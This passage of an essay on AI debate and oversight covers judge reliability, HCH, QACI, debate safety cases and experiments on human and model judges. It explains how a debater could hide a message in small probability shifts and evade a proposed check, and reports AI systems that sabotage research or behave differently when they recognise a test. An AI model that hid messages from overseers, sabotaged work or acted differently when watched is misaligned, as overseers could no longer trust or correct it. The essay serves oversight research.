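In the paper's example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against 100 requirements, one random requirement at a time. If only one requirement fails, a perfect check misses the problem 99 times in 100. With c = 90%, the upper bound on the chance of a miss is 99.1%, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. But a person who makes a mistake in one check out of ten will probably reject a good schedule long before completing 332 checks.

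Better checks make the method practical. In another example, a person has to confirm the result of multiplying two matrices. If they redo the whole multiplication with 93.8% reliability, they accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time. If they instead run five short random tests, each of which exposes a wrong result at least half the time, that maximum falls to 3.3%, and they still accept a right result at least 91% of the time. These figures use assumed levels of reliability, because no human took part.

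The condition on c is also strict, because it must hold at every point in every possible conversation, even if the AI system gives accurate answers in the most confusing way it can find. Showing that pharmacists read 98% of tables correctly on average would not show that the condition holds.

### A right verdict with something else attached

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, also from September 2026, examines what else a debate may convey to the judge even when it reaches the right verdict. In its example, a debater must show that a bridge is unsafe. Many true arguments would show this, and the debater chooses those that hint at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. A debater could likewise prove that the new dosing rule is safer using only examples that make the nurses look careless.

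The paper proves a narrower result about doubly-efficient debate with a human who answers partly at random. Alice must predict the probability of each step, and Bob must tolerate small differences because both are estimating. Alice can use this tolerance to send a hidden message, raising every prediction by a small amount Δ for "yes" and lowering every prediction by Δ for "no". As long as Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is now 150K rounded up, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the procedure itself would give. The information about the message in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, where T is the number of steps, until the message is fully readable.

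For K = 1, the largest safe shift is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, so Δ² × T reaches 1 after nearly six million steps. A pharmacist would never notice shifts this small. The theorem measures what an ideal reader could extract from the transcript and doesn't show that anybody's beliefs would change. It is better evidence that debates can leak information to another AI system, or to someone who analyses stored transcripts, than that they can sway the judge. The bridge example is closer to how people are persuaded, but the theorem doesn't cover a free choice among arguments in ordinary language.

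This criticism doesn't affect the guarantee of a correct verdict. It matters most when the same people judge one debate after another, because a pharmacist who has come to distrust the nurses may answer the next question differently.

As a partial remedy, the paper lets Bob object if Alice's predictions have shifted in one direction over the last W steps. Averaging over more steps reveals smaller shifts, and the check catches a constant shift of at least 1/(d√W). An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least three times in five, while an Alice who shifts her predictions by that much wins at most once in 150. To catch the shifts Alice could safely make before, W has to be more than 256, so the judge must examine hundreds of steps instead of one. Alice could still raise some predictions and lower others in a prearranged pattern, which would leave the average unchanged.

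## Picking out good answerers by example, test or trained model

The theorems about debate take the human's answers as given, so somebody still has to choose the human. A hospital that can't define good judgement can still choose an answerer by pointing to a pharmacist it trusts, setting candidates an examination, or using a language model that has learned from the writing of millions of people.

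### Naming a trusted person

The designers of HCH have to choose the person in it. Hubinger hopes that choosing carefully will make HCH safe, because it consists entirely of humans and developers can control what they do. He accepts that these people might still follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

Some supporters of HCH infer that if the chosen person would never deliberately mislead us, an HCH built from that person won't either. One critic compared this to inferring that someone who wouldn't do a certain thing wouldn't do it with a trillion dollars either. People who gain resources may keep the same values, but their plans usually change because they can do things that were impossible before.

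Suppose the pharmacist would lie only to prevent at least ten deaths, and only if they were nearly certain the lie would work. This has never come up in their twenty years on the wards, so their record of honesty is perfect. A million copies of the pharmacist could search for such opportunities and predict how the hospital would react to each lie, and they might find one in their first week. The perfect record is poor evidence of what the copies would do then, because it contains no similar cases.

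The comparison fits some copies better than others. The copy who sees only a table of kidney results has an hour, one question and no idea who is asking, so they have less opportunity to scheme than the pharmacist does in ordinary life. The copy at the top, who reads everybody's conclusions and writes the recommendation, is much more like the person with a trillion dollars. Developers who want to rely on somebody's character should therefore worry most about how that person behaves when they have a lot of knowledge and influence, which is also the hardest behavior to observe in advance.

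The argument for trusting HCH is that it does what the human would do. If the human would sometimes abandon the task for something more important, like Collman's altruistic judge, an assistant that always did the task it received would not be imitating the human. A supporter who replies that HCH only has to be an obedient research assistant would therefore need a different argument for its safety. Telling the human to follow a rulebook during training doesn't guarantee obedience, because a model that learned from this person might meet a stronger reason to break the rules than any in its training data, and the data would not determine what it did next.

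Small habits can matter as much as character. If the pharmacist understates a risk by 2% whenever they pass on somebody else's estimate, nobody on a ward would notice, and an interview panel would have no reason to look for it. But an estimate that passes through fifteen copies would shrink by about a quarter (0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74).

In practice the "human" would probably be a team with software, written procedures and outside advisers. Developers would have more to choose, and a second person may catch the first one's habitual mistakes. But a team is harder to vouch for, since we can know that each member is honest without knowing how they behave together.

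### Locating a person inside a model of the world

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, has proposed a way to pick out a person mathematically. The proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), is meant to give a very capable AI system an exactly defined goal. A person receives a large, distinctive computer file (the question) and, after a fixed time, saves another file (the answer). The AI system's goal depends on what the person would have saved if the first file had contained a different question.

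To make this exact, the definition uses mathematical hypotheses about the whole physical world. As *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* explains, a "carver" function splits a world into the question file and everything else. It also supplies a way to put different data in the file's place. A similar split locates the answer. In simplified form, the weight of an answer *a* to a new question *q′* is

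W(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) × P(*c*) × P(*d*),

where *w* is a possible world, *c* is a way of locating the question in it and *d* is a way of locating the answer. The sum covers every combination that yields *a* once *q′* has replaced the original file. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, work out the mathematics in full.

Most combinations locate nothing meaningful. Leake concedes that the extraction would return "garbage" in the immense majority of other worlds, but hopes that the signal from the cases where it works will be stronger than the noise. If 1% of the total weight belongs to combinations that find the person's real answer, and the other 99% is spread evenly over a billion meaningless files, the real answer has far more weight than any other file. But if 2% of the weight belonged to combinations that produce a file of zeros, that file would outweigh the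 real answer. Leake's hope therefore depends on the garbage being varied, which nobody has shown.

QACI avoids two problems that a definition of a good answerer has to solve. It doesn't have to describe a human at all, since it picks out one physical process by its location. Nor does it have to infer the pharmacist's values from their behaviour, because it can ask them to write down what they want after a long period of thought. (The answer can also request another session with a new question, which gives the pharmacist something like HCH's copies.)

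But it would locate a careless or dishonest pharmacist just as well. If the person misreads a table, the mathematical definition of the goal includes that mistake, and a very capable system would pursue the goal as defined. The designers still have to trust the person, and the objection about a trillion dollars is stronger here because the person's answer may determine what the AI system does with all its power.

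### What a test of judges has to show

Trust can also come from testing. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote a debate safety case that shows what a test would have to establish. The case is for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. It rests on four claims: the system has become good at debate, this skill implies that the system is mostly honest, the system will not become much less honest in use, and the company can tolerate occasional errors.

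Human judges matter most to the second claim. If judges reward persuasive falsehoods, a system can excel at debate while being dishonest. So a developer needs evidence that judges rarely reward wrong answers on the questions trained debaters bring them. The evidence must also cover mistakes that all the judges share, and the developer would have to renew it because training would continue while the system was in use.

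A judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. Suppose a judge reviews 48 answers from an AI system, and 36 of them are correct.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always agrees with the AI | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 | 75% |
| Catches half the errors | 30 of 36 | 6 of 12 | 75% |
| Catches every error, but is very suspicious | 24 of 36 | 12 of 12 | 75% |

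The first judge provides no oversight, but this judge's score still rises as the AI system improves, reaching 99% when the system is right 99% of the time. A useful test has to measure separately how many wrong answers the judge catches.

### People who knew that the AI was usually right

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with these proportions. They recruited 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of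 online research, without help from any other AI system.

Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This guidance did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have done slightly better than either group.

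The most worrying result is that people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research that was supposed to check them, even on the twelve questions it got wrong. One participant explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Christiano's rule for debates has the judge draw a similar conclusion when no one points out a flaw, but in a debate a skilled opponent has been looking for one. Here only the participant had looked, for 20 minutes, in a field they didn't know.

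The research had some value, because people's confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. But the guidance was mediocre. Experts thought only 39% of the questions GPT-4 suggested about its own wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

A preliminary experiment by the same team gave similar results. It had 192 participants, an older model and no online research. People who chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. People who also read an argument for each answer reached 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score.

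These findings conflict with a well-known 2022 study in which people talking to a language model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts and suggest that people did better on factual exam questions because they answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 75% of the time on any question. The person alone scores 70%. If they defer whenever they don't know, they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%, without detecting a single mistake in an unfamiliar field. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the two together no longer do better than the model alone.

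The transcripts fit this explanation. The human sent 4.5 messages on average in conversations that ended in a right answer, and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong answer. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the difference doesn't show that talking to the model did harm. But it gives little support to the idea that people succeeded by cross-examining the model.

Many other debate experiments have the AI system argue for the wrong answer half the time. This makes mistakes common enough to study, but it also gives the judge no reason to trust the system. In real use, judges will know that the system is usually right, and they may guess its answer even if nobody shows it to them. Some of the resulting trust is sensible. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a judge should accept its answer unless they find evidence at least 99 times as likely to turn up if the answer is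 wrong as if it is right. That standard is hard to meet in 20 minutes of research, and a dishonest system would benefit from it.

The experiment is weak evidence against debate itself, as Recchia and colleagues stress. They tested simple methods on people without relevant training, and nobody argued against GPT-4 over several rounds. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. A better model might make the judge's task more difficult, though, because its mistakes would be rarer and harder to find.

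### Judges with no answer key

Recchia and colleagues could count mistakes because experts had supplied the right answers. The debate safety case leaves out questions about values, such as how many clots are as bad as one bleed, but the remaining questions may not have known answers either. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that research on AI safety often involves forecasting the risks of systems that don't exist yet, or deciding what a model believes and intends. An AI company would want its judges to assess such work, but nobody would have the right answers to mark them against.

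Testers can fall back on checking whether people agree. Baig and colleagues asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. The proposals responded to questions like those real projects address. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair of researchers 53% of the time. After it, the figure was 68% among strongly confident preferences. The comparison was with researchers in the other conversation, so this agreement didn't simply come from people persuading one another. Some had misread a proposal at first, and the discussion exposed the mistake. Others disagreed about whether a technique would work.

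For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences between proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that researchers agree with the chosen answers on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. Rawls similarly recommended discarding cases that divide competent judges. Such filtering is a reasonable way to build a test, but it removes the close calls, where a company would most want help.

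Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that everybody shares, such as being too hopeful about new safety schemes. Testers could look for contradictions, for instance by asking the same question in two wordings, but a judge who is consistently too hopeful could still pass.

### Whether language models already know what people value

Shimi wrote in 2021 that defining good answerers was about as hard as defining human values, and concluded that it was incredibly hard. Matthew Barnett gives a reason to doubt that conclusion in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023).

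Barnett claims that GPT-4 can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as reliably as an average person, and that developers could soon use a model like it as an adequate "human value function". He was addressing an old worry about AI, that writing down everything people want seemed hopeless. Yudkowsky illustrated it with a wish. You want somebody to rescue your mother from a burning building, so you wish for her to be further from its centre. The wish comes true when the building explodes and throws her out. You also wanted her to be alive and healthy, and much else that you did not mention. Barnett replies that nobody has to write it all down. If you describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good, the answer is usually sensible.

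The usual reply is that the hard part is getting an AI system to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. In the hospital, a model might identify which of two true summaries of a trial is misleading and still write the misleading one if its training rewarded winning debates.

Barnett accepts the distinction and does not claim that GPT-4 cares about what people value. He argues that there were always two problems, specifying what people value and making a system pursue it, and that progress on the first counts even if the second remains unsolved. He also asks for more than understanding, since a system that understood people's values might still lie about them or refuse to answer. GPT-4 states its judgements openly, so people can check them against their own.

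If Barnett is right, defining a good answerer could be exactly as hard as defining human values, and neither would be very hard in his sense. A hospital could give a model the transcript of an answerer's work and ask whether the answerer was honest, stuck to the question and mentioned everything relevant. This is practical because models are much better now than in 2023.

A trained model would be of little use to a theorist. It is an exact function, like Christiano's R, but nobody can derive from its billions of parameters that the answerers it approves will make HCH safe. Barnett has shown how people might obtain judgements about values without a formal definition, but Shimi asked for properties that could appear in a proof.

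The model's judgements can also cause trouble when a powerful system uses them as its target. Suppose the model is reliable except that it greatly overrates one plan in a million. A hospital that uses it to compare ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering an overrated plan. An AI system that searches a billion plans for the highest score will encounter about a thousand, and will probably choose one. So a model about as good as a person may be good enough to mark answers but not to direct a search. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to require better than human judgement, because Yudkowsky's example concerned judgements that people already make. That is a fair reading of the example, but a search guided by such a model could still choose a bad plan.

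### Models as judges of safety research

Barnett's evidence comes mostly from everyday moral judgement and common sense. Baig and colleagues used 92 pairs of research proposals to test whether models can also stand in for expert judges where no answer key exists. They showed each model a pair and asked how likely researchers were to have preferred each proposal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. Almost every other model scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models at general tasks.

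With 92 pairs, each model's margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points. Fable 5 may be anywhere from barely better than chance to nearly as good as the researchers, and the test is too small to rank the other models. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one addressed it.

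The human figure is approximate too. Baig and colleagues estimated it by taking a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and checking whether the preferred proposal got the higher score. The two scores could come from different people, one of whom might be a harsher marker. Agreement was 83% on the 50 proposal pairs where a single researcher had scored both proposals, so the gap between people and models may be wider than it looks.

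A commenter on *TASTE* thought that both the researchers and Fable 5 had too little time. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. Longer reflection might raise both scores or change the preferred answers. The test counts the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model that disagrees with them could also be right. But superior insight is unlikely to explain scores near 50%, because the researchers held these preferences confidently and by a wide margin.

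Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap, and they point to Fable 5's better score on pairs from different questions.

Training a model to replace expert judges may be difficult. If testers can score experiment designs by their results, developers can train a model on those scores to judge new designs. This method can't produce a good judge of proposals whose value depends on what future AI systems will be like. For now, a developer who replaced expert judges with a model would have the least evidence that it judges well on the questions where nobody could catch its mistakes.

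### Good conduct described in prose

Developers train models to behave well without a formal definition of good behaviour. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models, which it uses in training. The previous version listed separate principles, while the new one explains in ordinary prose why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. This is close to what Christiano calls corrigible, though the constitution contains no equation for it.

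Barnett's argument helps explain how this could work. A model that has learned English has already learned in detail what people mean by honesty or good sense, so a description can rely on that, much as a hospital's code of conduct relies on what pharmacists already know. But those words are vague, so two readers can accept the same sentence about honesty and still disagree about whether the alarming summary of the trial was misleading.

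Testing whether a model follows the description is difficult because the model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. The constitution calls for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

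A hospital that planted a misleading table to test its model would have the same difficulty. If the model recognised the table as a test and reported the problem, the hospital would still not know what the model would do with a misleading table that nobody had planted.
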